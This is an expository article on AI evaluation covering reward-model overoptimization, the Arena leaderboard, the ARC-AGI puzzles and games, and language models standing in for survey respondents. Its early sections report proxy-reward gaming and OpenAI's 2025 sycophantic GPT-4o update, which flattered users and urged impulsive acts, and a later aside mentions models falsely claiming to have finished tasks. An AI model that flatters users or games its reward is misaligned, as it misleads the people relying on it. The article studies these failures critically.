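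### Training a model to win votes

Companies also use votes to train models. People compare pairs of replies to the same request, and a second model, called a reward model, learns to predict their choices. It gives each reply a number r, and the usual formula for the probability that people prefer reply A is

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A))

This is the Bradley–Terry formula again, applied to single replies instead of whole models. Training adjusts the reward model to lower its log-loss on the choices people made. The company then tunes the language model by reinforcement learning to make high-reward replies more probable. A simpler method, best-of-n, leaves the language model unchanged, has it write n replies, and keeps the one with the highest reward.

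*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* measured what happens when developers optimise a language model too much against a reward model. Collecting enough human verdicts would have been expensive, so the OpenAI researchers used a large reward model, which they called the gold model, in place of human judges. It compared pairs of replies, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of these comparisons to predict its choices. They then optimised a language model against one of the smaller reward models and scored the results with the gold model.

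The smaller model's score kept rising, but the gold score rose and then fell. For best-of-n, the gold score followed

R(d) = d(α − βd)

Here α and β are constants fitted to the data, and d measures how far the selection has moved the replies from what the language model would normally write. It depends only on n, through d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n. The curve peaks at d = α/(2β). With the invented constants α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold score peaks at 1 when d = 2, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 150 replies. Choosing the best of 60,000 gives d = 3.16 and a gold score of only 0.66. The researchers worked out the formula from data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted their results up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall, with log d replacing the second d in the formula.

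Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better gold scores. Ordinary random errors can't explain the fall, because a higher score would still mean higher expected quality, as with the essay prizes. Either extreme errors must have been common, or the optimisation must have found replies that the smaller model overrated for some systematic reason.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern in methods that tune the language model directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model. The tuned models' win rate, with GPT-4 as the judge, followed the curve that the OpenAI researchers had found for reinforcement learning. Correcting for length during training did not prevent the decline, and may have made it worse. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that the OpenAI study never established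 a law for how the curve depends on the number of comparisons, which a developer would need to know to decide how many to buy.

Both experiments used another model as the standard of true quality. They show that replies can get worse by that standard while the proxy improves, but it is less certain where quality would peak with human judges.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

OpenAI saw something similar in a product in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI finished releasing it on Friday, April 25. By Sunday the problem was clear, and on Monday the company began restoring the previous version. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's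 *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. Such feedback can favour agreeable replies. OpenAI's early assessment was that this reward and several other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the main reward signal that had been limiting flattery. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's forum, quotes the company's first explanation, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

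OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. Its automatic evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests measured flattery, and OpenAI went ahead because of the users' reactions. Those reactions were a poor check for flattery, because if users reward flattery with a thumbs-up, it will raise the model's score on a test of whether users like it. OpenAI later said that the decision was wrong and that it would let behaviour problems block a release even when the metrics looked good.

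### What a vote records

An Arena vote records which reply a visitor preferred, but the visitor doesn't have to check either reply. Chiang and colleagues tested how much this matters by giving a random sample of comparisons to graduate students, who checked the facts with a search engine and spent three to five minutes on each comparison. The students did not know which models had written the replies.

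| GPT-4 Turbo against | Voters' agreement with each expert (%) | Experts' agreement with each other (%) | GPT-4 Turbo's wins, by voters (%) | GPT-4 Turbo's wins, by each expert (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 73 and 78 | 90 | 81 | 89 and 87 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 74 and 83 | 79 | 76 | 83 and 89 |

Chiang and colleagues conclude that the votes are of decent quality. Voters agreed with the experts less often than the experts agreed with each other, which Chiang and colleagues attribute mostly to voters making mistakes or missing factual errors. The experts disagreed with each other mainly because some requests have no single right answer. The voters picked the right winner in both pairings but understated its lead. The 81% win rate from voters corresponds to a lead of about 250 points on the rating scale, and the 87% to 89% from experts corresponds to about 330 to 370. A model whose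 errors take a few minutes to find therefore loses fewer votes than it should.

Voters may also reward length and formatting. In August 2024, the site's operators introduced a correction for these, which adds terms to the rating formula. With length alone it becomes

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B + cL)/400))

where L is how much longer A's reply is than B's, and c is the number of rating points that each unit of extra length is worth. The software estimates c from the votes together with the ratings, which is possible because the same model's replies vary in length. Suppose A beats B 57% of the time, a lead of 49 points, but usually writes longer replies, and the votes suggest that the extra length is worth 40 points. A's corrected lead is then only 9 points. When the operators first applied the correction, to length and to formatting such as headings, lists and bold type, GPT-4o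 mini fell in the ranking and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose.

The correction reduces the advantage of padding replies, but it makes the same adjustment when a reply is longer because it contains more useful information. It also adjusts only for features that the operators have chosen to measure. A flattering reply, or a confident one with a wrong date, may be of ordinary length, so correcting for length wouldn't address these problems.

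When it became a company, Arena promised that its ranking would "faithfully reflect our community’s preferences by design"; it does not claim to measure correctness alone. In January, before its latest change of name, LMArena (2026) announced that it had raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.7 billion and had more than 5 million monthly users. It earns its money by selling evaluations to AI companies, and it names OpenAI, Google and xAI among those using its evaluations to improve their models. All three have models in its public ranking. According to UA.News' *Arena raises $200 million at a $3.1 billion valuation*, it has since raised another $200 million and added a category for alignment, which covers taking unauthorized actions and falsely claiming to have finished a task. Visitors could easily miss either fault when comparing two replies.

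## ARC-AGI: a test meant to resist preparation

Developers can prepare for SWE-bench or for Arena's voters because they know what kind of request is coming. In 2019 François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a set of puzzles that he hoped nobody could practise for. It is now known as ARC-AGI (AGI is short for artificial general intelligence) and has had three versions. Scores on each began low and then rose steeply, and people disagree about why.

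### Buying skill

In the 1970s many people thought that playing chess well required the full range of human reasoning. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, but researchers learned very little about human thought from it. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) explains why. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays well must have a general ability to learn. A program's developers can give it the same skill by building in knowledge of the game or supplying huge amounts of practice. OpenAI Five, a program for the video game Dota 2, trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top players, but within days of its public release, weaker players had found reliable ways to beat it.

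Chollet's extreme case is a lookup table that stores the right move for many situations in a game and, in a new situation, makes the move stored for the most similar one. With enough entries it can play any given video game well, but it learns nothing that would help with a different game.

He therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills over some range of tasks. Priors are the relevant knowledge a system has before it starts on a task. Experience is the relevant new information it receives while practising. Generalisation difficulty is how far a good solution has to go beyond what worked in practice. Leaving out the weights he gives to different tasks, each task contributes

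skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

Chollet measures the last three as shares of the shortest computer program that does the task well enough. In an invented example, two systems solve the same puzzle, so skill is 1 for both. The first already contains 10% of the solution, gets 30% from the puzzle's examples and works out the other 60%. It scores 0.6/(0.1 + 0.3) = 1.5. The second has practised on a million similar puzzles, so it starts with 70% of the solution, gets 10% from the examples and works out the other 20%. It scores 0.2/(0.7 + 0.1) = 0.25. By this definition, the first shows six times as much intelligence as the second, even though their answers are identical.

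Nobody can calculate these quantities for a real system, because no general procedure finds the shortest program for a task. But a test can keep priors and experience low for everyone who takes it, and Chollet tried to do this with ARC.

### Solving a puzzle

An ARC puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. In each pair, the same unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver then gets one more input grid and has to construct the output grid, including choosing its height and width.

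This invented puzzle is similar to one of Chollet's. In the first pair, the input is a large black grid with three blue crosses, two green squares and a red bar, and the output is a small grid with one blue cross. The rule might be to copy the blue shape, the cross, or the most common shape. In the second pair, the input has four red squares and two blue crosses, and the output is a red square, which rules out copying the blue shape or the cross. In the third, a green rectangle covers more cells than everything else together, but the output is a small purple hook that appears three times, so the rule can't be to copy the shape that takes up the most space. The test input has five yellow arches and four blue crosses. Copying the most common shape gives one yellow arch, a shape that appears in none of the examples.

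Solving this puzzle requires counting, and treating a group of touching cells as one object. Chollet tried to restrict the puzzles to knowledge that people probably have from birth, about objects, small numbers, simple geometry and things that pursue goals. The puzzles use no words, and each has its own rule. Some puzzles are kept hidden for official scoring.

At least one of three people with high IQs solved each puzzle. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reports that two people who tried the hidden puzzles scored 97% and 98%. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) describes a later independent study of the 400 puzzles in the public evaluation set, with 316 participants.

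### The o3 result

The winner of the first competition, in 2020, solved 20% of the hidden puzzles with a program that tried vast numbers of combinations of simple grid operations. Together, the entrants solved 49%, mostly in the same way, so brute force could solve about half of the puzzles. Over the next four years, developers scaled up language models by a factor of more than 10,000, but the best score rose only to about 34%. In the 2024 competition, the winning team scored 53.5% with a model that adapted itself to each puzzle as it worked.

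In December 2024 the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet and Mike Knoop had set up to run the competitions, tested a preview of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reports a score of 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. The cost is uncertain. Chollet and colleagues later estimated it at $200 a puzzle for the lower score and $20,000 for the higher, but Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, noted a figure of $6,677 for the cheaper run on the 400 public puzzles, or about $17 each. OpenAI had trained this o3 on ARC's public training set. The o3 it released four months later was a different version and scored 53% at its medium setting.

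### Harder puzzles in the same format

By then, four competitions had used the same 100 hidden puzzles, and the organisers had given out roughly 10,000 scores on them. This was a problem because entrants learned slightly more about the puzzles from each score.

ARC-AGI-2 replaced them in March 2025. It kept the coloured grids, but its puzzles combine several rules, apply a rule repeatedly, or change a rule according to context. In one, the solver has to cut out a framed area, resize the coloured pieces around it, and fit each piece into the hole of the same shape. Chollet and colleagues tested 407 members of the public and kept only puzzles that at least two people had solved. People can solve 100% of ARC-AGI-2 in that sense, but averaged by puzzle, 75% of individual attempts succeeded.

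Early tests had suggested that o3 might score below 30% on the new version, according to Maginative's *OpenAI's o3 Sets New Record, Scoring 87.5% on ARC-AGI Benchmark*. The released o3 scored 3.0% in May 2025, tying for the best result at the time. Chollet and colleagues generally treat scores below 5% as noise.

Little more than a year later, models could solve nearly all the puzzles. Alberto's July 2026 newsletter article *OpenAI GPT-5.6* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored over 90% on both versions at a negligible cost per puzzle. The same month, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

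### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026 and consists of 135 small video games, 110 of them hidden. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes games in which the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the controls or the goal, so the player has to experiment, work out what the goal is, and then plan how to win. Nothing moves between turns, so quick reflexes don't help.

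The foundation had 486 people try 414 candidate games at a test centre in San Francisco. A game qualified only if at least two of the ten people who tried it finished every level the first time they played.

Scoring depends on the number of actions a player takes. If the median person who completed a level needed h actions and the AI system needed a, the system's score for that level is

(h/a)²

with a limit on the credit for beating people. A system that takes twice as many actions as the person gets 25%. Time spent thinking is free. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels the first is worth 1/15 of the total and the last 5/15.

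The best model at release, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. A system would get about the same score by clearing the first level of four of the 55 hidden games at human speed and nothing else. The foundation had at first compared systems with the second-best of the ten people, and The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported a top score of 0.37% under that rule.

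GPT-5.6 Sol raised the record to 7.8% in July, and Opus 5 reached 30.2% later that month. On September 3, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the new model scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% in another.

The statement that humans can solve every game means only that at least two people in ten finished each one. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the recorded games that the average tester scored 48% on the public set, while Alberto writes that people reliably score above 90%. OpenAI has an interest in a low figure, but its estimate is believable because anyone slower than the median loses points on that level, and anyone who gives up gets nothing for the levels they miss.

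### Better reasoning or more practice

ARC Prize believes that leading models were exposed to the first two versions during training, whether or not their developers intended it. The public puzzles had been on GitHub since 2019. When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on grids of numbers, the model's reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which is ARC's colour code, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours. The model had therefore learned the format, but the test doesn't show how much this raised its score.

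A developer can give a model much more practice than this by having it invent new puzzles, solve them, check the solutions with a program and train on the reasoning that worked. *ARC-AGI-3* says that this can produce millions of puzzles. Chollet had wanted ARC to avoid tasks for which people could generate new data at will, but in 2025 a team from Nvidia won the ARC-AGI-2 competition, scoring 24%, with a small model and computer-generated training data. As with SWE-bench, keeping the test items hidden does not stop a model from practising on others of the same type.

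The fall in cost is weaker evidence of better reasoning than it first appears. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* plots scores against cost per task, on the view that intelligence includes solving problems efficiently. A system that is better at finding rules should need less computing per puzzle, but so should one trained on a million similar puzzles, because its developer did most of the computing during training.

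Transfer to the next version is more informative. Models that did well on one version did badly on the next. The system that won the 2024 competition scored 56% on ARC-AGI-1 and 2.5% on ARC-AGI-2, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored over 90% on both but 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. That suggests much of their skill was specific to the earlier puzzles. But the new versions were also harder in other ways. People solved many of the original puzzles almost at once, but spent 2.7 minutes on average on those in ARC-AGI-2. ARC-AGI-3 adds exploration and squares its penalties, so its percentages are not comparable with the older ones. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) says that every version is meant to be "easy for humans, hard for AI", so low scores at release are partly a result of how the designers chose the puzzles.

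ARC Prize made the hidden games in ARC-AGI-3 deliberately unlike the public ones, which should reduce the value of practice. It attributes Opus 5's lead to stronger logical reasoning. The model turned some games into algebra and worked out equations for reflections, which the testers had not seen a model do before. Astra kept notes in its own shorthand for where objects were and which actions had to come next. With its provider's settings, it used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had wrongly expected AI systems to need much more exploration than people, even when the systems won.

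On Witness, Guanghan Ning's private set of puzzle games, Opus 5 tied with two other models and improved far less over its predecessor than it had on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a game built from common mechanics before making a move, but scored below the older Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks these results are consistent with Opus 5 having been trained on similar games, and The Decoder points out that it was the first Anthropic model developed after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. But Witness is one person's test, and Anthropic has not explained the gain on ARC-AGI-3.

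Opus 5 had probably become better at reasoning and also had more relevant practice. The evidence does not show how much each contributed.

### Remembering between moves

Both explanations concern the model itself, but a model plays these games through a scaffold, which ARC Prize calls a harness. The foundation originally refused, with good reason, to count any harness made for the games. Researchers at Duke University built one after studying three public games, and it contained their ideas about how to play. The harness raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another game the model scored 0% with or without it.

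In July OpenAI raised a different objection. The standard harness threw away a model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time from past moves and its own brief notes. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. OpenAI turned on two settings from its own products. One keeps the reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarises old material instead of losing it. With both on, GPT-5.6 Sol nearly tripled its score on the public games and produced a sixth as much text.

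Chollet accepted much of this. In a reply quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out harnesses that contain knowledge of the benchmark but allowed general settings open to every customer, provided testers report the settings and the cost. ARC Prize now publishes results for both set-ups.

| Model, games and reasoning setting | Standard set-up (%) | Provider's context management (%) |
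|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public games, maximum | 13.3 | 38.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra, hidden games, maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra, hidden games, high | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra, hidden games, none | 35.2 | 96.7 |

OpenAI ran the tests in the first row, and ARC Prize ran the others. Which column to use depends on the comparison. People at the test centre could remember their thinking from the previous move, so a set-up that lets a model do the same seems fairer for comparing models with people. For comparing models from different companies, the standard set-up has the advantage of being the same for all. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises launch coverage, including TNW's own, that compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Those scores come from different set-ups, and the proper comparison is Astra's 62.7% with Sol's 7.8%.

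The surrounding software can't explain the whole rise, because Astra scored eight times as much as Sol with the same harness. The model itself must have improved at these games. The provider's settings account for nearly all of the remaining distance to 100%. Unlike the Duke harness, these settings contain no strategies for the games, so using the retained information still depends on the model's own ability.

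Better memory also made the test cheaper to run. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 a game, compared with about $470 a game for its 62.7% run. ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they finished.

### What a perfect score leaves open

ARC Prize calls Astra's results a major milestone, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* quotes the foundation's president, Greg Kamradt, describing "a meaningful step change". But the foundation also writes that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the foundation says they don't represent the complexity of the real world. It had already said when it launched ARC-AGI-3, before Astra's results, that a perfect score would not prove general intelligence.

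Chollet meant his definition to be useful to researchers and never presented it as the only correct one. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, doubts that learning new skills efficiently is all people mean by intelligence, but accepts it as one sign of intelligence. A list of separate human abilities would cover more, but each ability would need a test with the same protection against practice.

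The scores only partly measure intelligence as Chollet defines it. Counting actions captures the experience a system gets inside a game, but not what it learned about such games in training, which belongs under priors in his formula. Two models with the same score could therefore differ greatly in intelligence by that definition, like the two invented systems above, and outsiders would need to know what each had trained on to tell them apart.

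Chollet also wrote that a good benchmark should show a statistical relationship between its scores and success at a range of real tasks. *ARC-AGI-3* offers a historical argument instead. ARC-AGI-1 scores reflected the arrival of reasoning models in late 2024, and progress on ARC-AGI-2 coincided with the spread of useful coding agents. The evidence from Astra is mixed. TNW reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave it 61 on a general ability index, the same as the model it replaced, although its ARC-AGI-3 score had risen eightfold. The firm rebuilt the index with harder tasks the next day, so the old version may have been too easy to show the improvement.

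## Surveys answered by language models

Unlike an ARC puzzle, a survey question such as "How often do you have trouble falling asleep?" has no single right answer. A pollster asks it to learn what share of people choose each option. Some researchers and companies now put such questions to language models instead of people. The aim is distribution matching, which means that the models' answers should include each option in the same proportion as people's answers do.

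Language models are attractive as survey respondents mostly because they are fast and cheap. Chen, Zhu and Zheng note in *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) that a model can in principle approximate in minutes a survey that would otherwise take months and cost thousands of dollars.

### From backstories to silicon samples

*Out of One, Many* (2022), by Lisa Argyle and colleagues, introduced the method using GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. The researchers turned the demographic details of real participants in the American National Election Studies, an academic survey of voters, into short first-person backstories. GPT-3 read each backstory and answered as that person. Together, the answers form a "silicon sample". Because the backstories come from a proper survey, the sample has the right mix of people even if the model's training text does not.

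Argyle and colleagues tested whether one model could reproduce the attitudes of many different groups, a property they called "algorithmic fidelity". *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) puts the correlations between the model's answers and people's at 0.90 to 0.94. Some of this agreement may have come from details that gave the answer away, such as an American's party, which largely predicts their vote. Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025), in *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, cite later work in which models did worse without such details. Argyle and colleagues recommended the method only for subjects where someone had first established its fidelity.

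*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023) soon provided counter-evidence. Santurkar and colleagues tested models on 1,498 questions from surveys by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. A version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had tuned on human feedback tended to give only the dominant view of certain groups, with an approval rating above 99% for Joe Biden. One would expect a model to lose the frequencies of different human answers when its training rewards a single preferred answer.

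Companies sell the method anyway, including the survey firm Qualtrics and the newer Synthetic Users (Mother Jones, *Polling has an AI respondent problem*, 2026). In March 2026 the news site Axios reported that most people trust their doctors and nurses. The article did not mention at first that this finding came from a simulation by the start-up Aaru (Key, *It's kind of like magic*, 2026).

### The average, the spread and the individual

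A silicon sample can resemble a human one in its average, in the spread of its answers, or in each individual's answers. In 2026, Pew tested a current model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, by repeating three of its own surveys with "digital twins". Each of several thousand panel members had an AI counterpart with the same characteristics (Pew Research Center, *Methodology*, 2026). Pew Research Center's *How well synthetic polls capture the diversity of public opinion* (2026) gives these results for the question about sleep.

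| Trouble falling asleep | US adults (%) | AI respondents (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Every day | 6 | 0 |
| Most days | 14 | 1 |
| Some days | 36 | 77 |
| Rarely | 33 | 21 |
| Never | 10 | 0 |

Only 1% of the AI respondents chose "every day", "most days" or "never", compared with 30% of people. The averages are still close. If "every day" counts as 1 and "never" as 5, people average 3.27 and the AI respondents 3.20, so someone who compared only the averages would think the simulation had worked very well.

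Two measures are common for comparing spreads. One is the earth-mover's distance, also called the Wasserstein distance, which treats each distribution as piles of earth along the answer scale. It is the smallest average number of steps the earth has to move to turn one distribution into the other. For the sleep question, it is 0.58 steps.

The Jensen–Shannon divergence, the square of the distance used earlier for language inference, ignores the order of the answers. Suppose somebody tosses a coin to choose between the human sample and the simulated one, then shows you one answer from the chosen sample. The divergence is the average information, in bits, that you gain from the answer about which sample it came from. It again runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (no answer in common), and is about 0.20 for the sleep question.

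The two measures can lead to different conclusions. If every person answered "every day", a model that always answered "most days" and one that always answered "never" would both have a divergence of 1, but their earth-mover's distances would be 1 and 4. The divergence also gives little weight to rare answers. If 2% of people give an answer that the model never gives, that adds only 0.01 to the divergence. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) compared models with human security experts and found that the models consistently looked better on this divergence than on a measure that heavily penalises errors in rare answers.

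Neither measure compares answers person by person, so the totals can match perfectly while every answer is wrong, as with system C on the 20 new essays.

### Right effects, bunched answers

The sleep question is typical of Pew's results. 47% of the questions had at least one answer that no AI respondent chose, which never happened with people. The digital-twin method should have made this less likely, since two twins with similar profiles can answer differently.

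Models' answers bunch in the same way in experiments. Zhang and colleagues gave 11 models, all now old, the tasks from nine published experiments on business decisions. In one, a manager orders stock before knowing how much customers will want. People order too little of high-profit products and too much of low-profit ones, and nine of the 11 models did the same. The best models reproduced the findings of seven of the nine experiments. But even the strong models' answers clustered on a few values, while people's ranged widely. For one of the better models, Llama 70B, this difference in spread accounted for more than 70% of the earth-mover's distance between its answers and people's in four of the experiments.

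An effect is a difference between two averages, so it can remain when answers bunch together. Bunching can also make the effect easier to detect. Suppose two groups of 50 differ by one unit on average. If answers within each group have a standard deviation of 5, the difference has a standard error of 1 and could easily be chance. If the standard deviation is 1, the standard error is 0.2, and the same difference is very unlikely to be chance. A simulated experiment may therefore look far more conclusive than the same experiment on people.

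A language model can also get the direction of an effect right but its size badly wrong. In a forecasting experiment, Zhang and colleagues measured how strongly forecasters reacted to their latest error, on a scale where 0 means ignoring it. When demand was unstable, the ideal reaction was 0.94. People reacted slightly too little, at 0.89, and GPT-4 far too little, at 0.33. Both results count as underreaction, so GPT-4 passed the test, although its shortfall was about 12 times as large as people's.

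*Beyond Averages* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared ten models with a survey that was unlikely to be in their training data, because the answers were never released. In 2010, 52 Koreans in their twenties said which instant noodles they would buy, and how many packs, under 12 different promotions. The paper also compared the models with a baseline that pools the human answers from all 12 promotions and predicts that distribution for each one.

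| Source of the answers | Earth-mover's distance from people, number of packs |
|---|---|
| Pooled human answers, ignoring the promotion | 0.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model | 1.47 |
| Everyone buys the human average for that promotion | 2.67 |

No model came closer to people than the pooled baseline, which had a large advantage because it used the same answers it was meant to predict. Moon and colleagues also point out that the promotions changed people's answers only modestly. Most models were nearer to the last row of the table, where nobody differs from the average. The models did much better at choosing brands, where the best one had a divergence of 0.014, against 0.074 for the pooled baseline, although the prompts helped by including each person's usual brand preferences.

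Asking the models to reason first made the match worse. The divergence, averaged over all tasks and models, rose from 0.264 without reasoning to 0.290 with structured reasoning. Moon and colleagues suggest that writing out a justification commits the model to one answer and narrows the spread. Zhang and colleagues, however, found that reasoning often brought the models' averages closer to people's but did little to bring the spread closer.

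Part of the bunching may come from how researchers ask. In one of their two methods, Chen and colleagues told the model to predict how a specific person would answer. The best guess for each person is often the most common answer, so a model that guesses well will give that answer far more often than people do, just as system A in the essay example passed every essay.

### Asking for the whole distribution

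The other method is to describe a person and ask the model for the probability of each answer. Chen and colleagues compared the two methods using two Claude models and two of Meta's Llama models. They took ten questions from the General Social Survey, which covers American attitudes, and 16 from the World Values Survey, which covers 63 countries in their data. They also built a lookup table that predicts a person's answer from the most common answer among other people with the same demographics.

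| Measure | American survey | World survey |
|---|---|---|
| Divergence, single answers | 0.056–0.090 | 0.23–0.38 |
| Divergence, whole distributions | 0.011–0.023 | 0.037–0.046 |
| Individuals predicted correctly, best model (%) | 59 | 28 |
| Individuals predicted correctly, lookup table (%) | 59 | 39 |

The range for whole distributions in the world survey leaves out the smallest model, because 85% of its replies were unusable.

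The models came much closer to people when they were asked for distributions. Chen and colleagues overstate the American result when they call it "essentially the human distribution". If people split evenly on a yes-or-no question and a model puts the yes vote at 65%, the divergence is only 0.017, near the middle of the range in the table. An opinion poll with that 15-point error would be useless for most purposes.

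Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SIMBENCH*, use a scale on which such errors are easier to see. They combined 20 datasets, including opinion surveys, moral dilemmas and the language inference items on which labellers disagreed. In its simplest form, the score for a question is

score = 100 × (1 − D(people, model) / D(people, equal shares))

where D is the share of answers that would have to change to turn one distribution into the other. A perfect match scores 100, and giving every option the same share scores 0. On Pew's sleep question, 41.4% of the AI answers would have to change, compared with 29.7% if each option had a fifth of the answers. The score is therefore about −39, even though the AI respondents' average was nearly perfect.

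Of the 45 models that Hu and colleagues tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest, at 40.8, and ten scored below 0. These models date from early 2025 or before, and larger models generally did better, so newer ones may well score higher. More reasoning did not help here either. The models did best on ordinary opinion questions and worse on choices between risky options. On conspiracy beliefs and ratings of jokes, even the best models often did worse than a guess that gives every answer an equal share.

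Hu and colleagues also compared 13 models before and after instruction tuning, the further training that makes a model follow requests. Tuning improved scores by up to 40 points on questions where people mostly agree, but lowered them on the questions that divide people most. The tuned models followed the instructions better but lost some of the variety in their answers. Whether tuning helps a simulation depends on how divided the population is, which a researcher may not know before surveying them.

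### Describing a group without answering like its members

The lower half of Chen and colleagues' table reports results for individuals. On the American survey, the best model only tied with the lookup table, while a standard statistical method using the same demographic facts reached 62%. On the world survey, every model did much worse than the lookup table. Giving partial credit for near misses did not change the result.

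The models also made answers within each group too uniform. Suppose a population has two equal groups, and half of each group favours a policy. A model that has everyone in one group favour it and everyone in the other oppose it still gets the overall split right. Chen and colleagues measured this uniformity by the share of the variation in answers that group membership explains, which is 0% for the people in this example and 100% for the model. Political views explained about 1.5% of the variation in real Americans' confidence in banks, but up to about 67% in the models' answers. The larger Claude model exaggerated differences between groups more than the smaller one.

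A model can therefore describe a population's answers fairly well without answering as any member of it would. When it estimates that 36% of adults have trouble sleeping on some days, it is doing what an experienced pollster might do without sharing the respondents' opinions or sleeping habits.

The evidence does not show that models lack human-like judgement in general. People of the same age, sex and education disagree with each other, so no method that knows only these facts can predict individuals very well. Chen and colleagues tested only demographic descriptions and say that richer ones might give better results. In the experiments on noodles and stock orders, models' answers also often changed in the same direction as people's when a price or a profit changed. This is some evidence that models respond to the same considerations as people, which a fixed table of frequencies could not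 do. The next case is Centaur, a model designed to predict people's choices trial by trial.

### When a population estimate is enough

Defenders of silicon samples can reply that most surveys don't need to predict individual answers. A city deciding whether its police should wear cameras wants to know how many residents are in favour. In a 2025 position paper, Anthis and colleagues reviewed comparisons between models and people and concluded that simulation is a promising research method, according to the summary in *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (2026). They recommend giving models more context and training them on data from the field being studied.

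The defenders' best evidence comes from market research. PyMC Labs, working with Colgate-Palmolive, had models say in their own words whether they would buy a product. Software then compared each reply with reference statements for the points on a rating scale. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) reports that, over 57 surveys with 9,300 human responses, the method reproduced people's ranking of products at about 90% of human test–retest reliability. That is a demanding standard, since people do not give exactly the same answers when asked twice. The spread of answers was also realistic. Both companies have an interest in the result, but it suggests that bunching depends partly on how the models are asked.

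A ranking can also be right despite errors that would ruin other estimates. If a model overstates interest in every product by ten points, the most popular product still comes first. Errors in the numbers matter more in election forecasts. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* compared synthetic data with polling averages in 14 races. The synthetic data had a root-mean-square error of 8.3 points on the margin between the parties, compared with 6.4 for the polling averages. Verasight sells surveys of real people, and 14 races are too few to be sure of the difference, but the result gives campaigns no reason to give up polling.

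Accuracy probably also depends on how familiar the question is. Results from the General Social Survey have been public for decades, so a model may have been trained on them, and Chen and colleagues accept that this could improve its estimates for the population. Pew, by contrast, ran its simulations close to the dates of new surveys. When asked whether the United States or China gains more from their trade, 98% of the AI respondents chose China, compared with 42% of people. A pollster Key interviewed thought simulation might be adequate for a routine market-research tracker but could fail on anything novel.

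Researchers therefore need human answers to check against. *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026) argues that researchers have to show that simulated answers are faithful to human ones for each procedure and use, and cannot infer this from a model's general ability. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* proposes using human evidence about the specific target to decide whether to trust the simulated answers, correct them or abandon them. This weakens the case for simulation, because anyone who has surveyed people about a question already has an answer to it. Simulation saves money only if researchers can check some questions and rely on the model for others, which assumes that the unchecked questions are similar enough to the checked ones.

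A good overall estimate doesn't justify conclusions about groups. When Chen and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to find which group held a view most strongly, it picked the wrong group in half of the American cases and 72% of the international ones. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (2026), Pew's summary, reports especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults. A company deciding which customers to advertise to needs to know which group holds a view most strongly.

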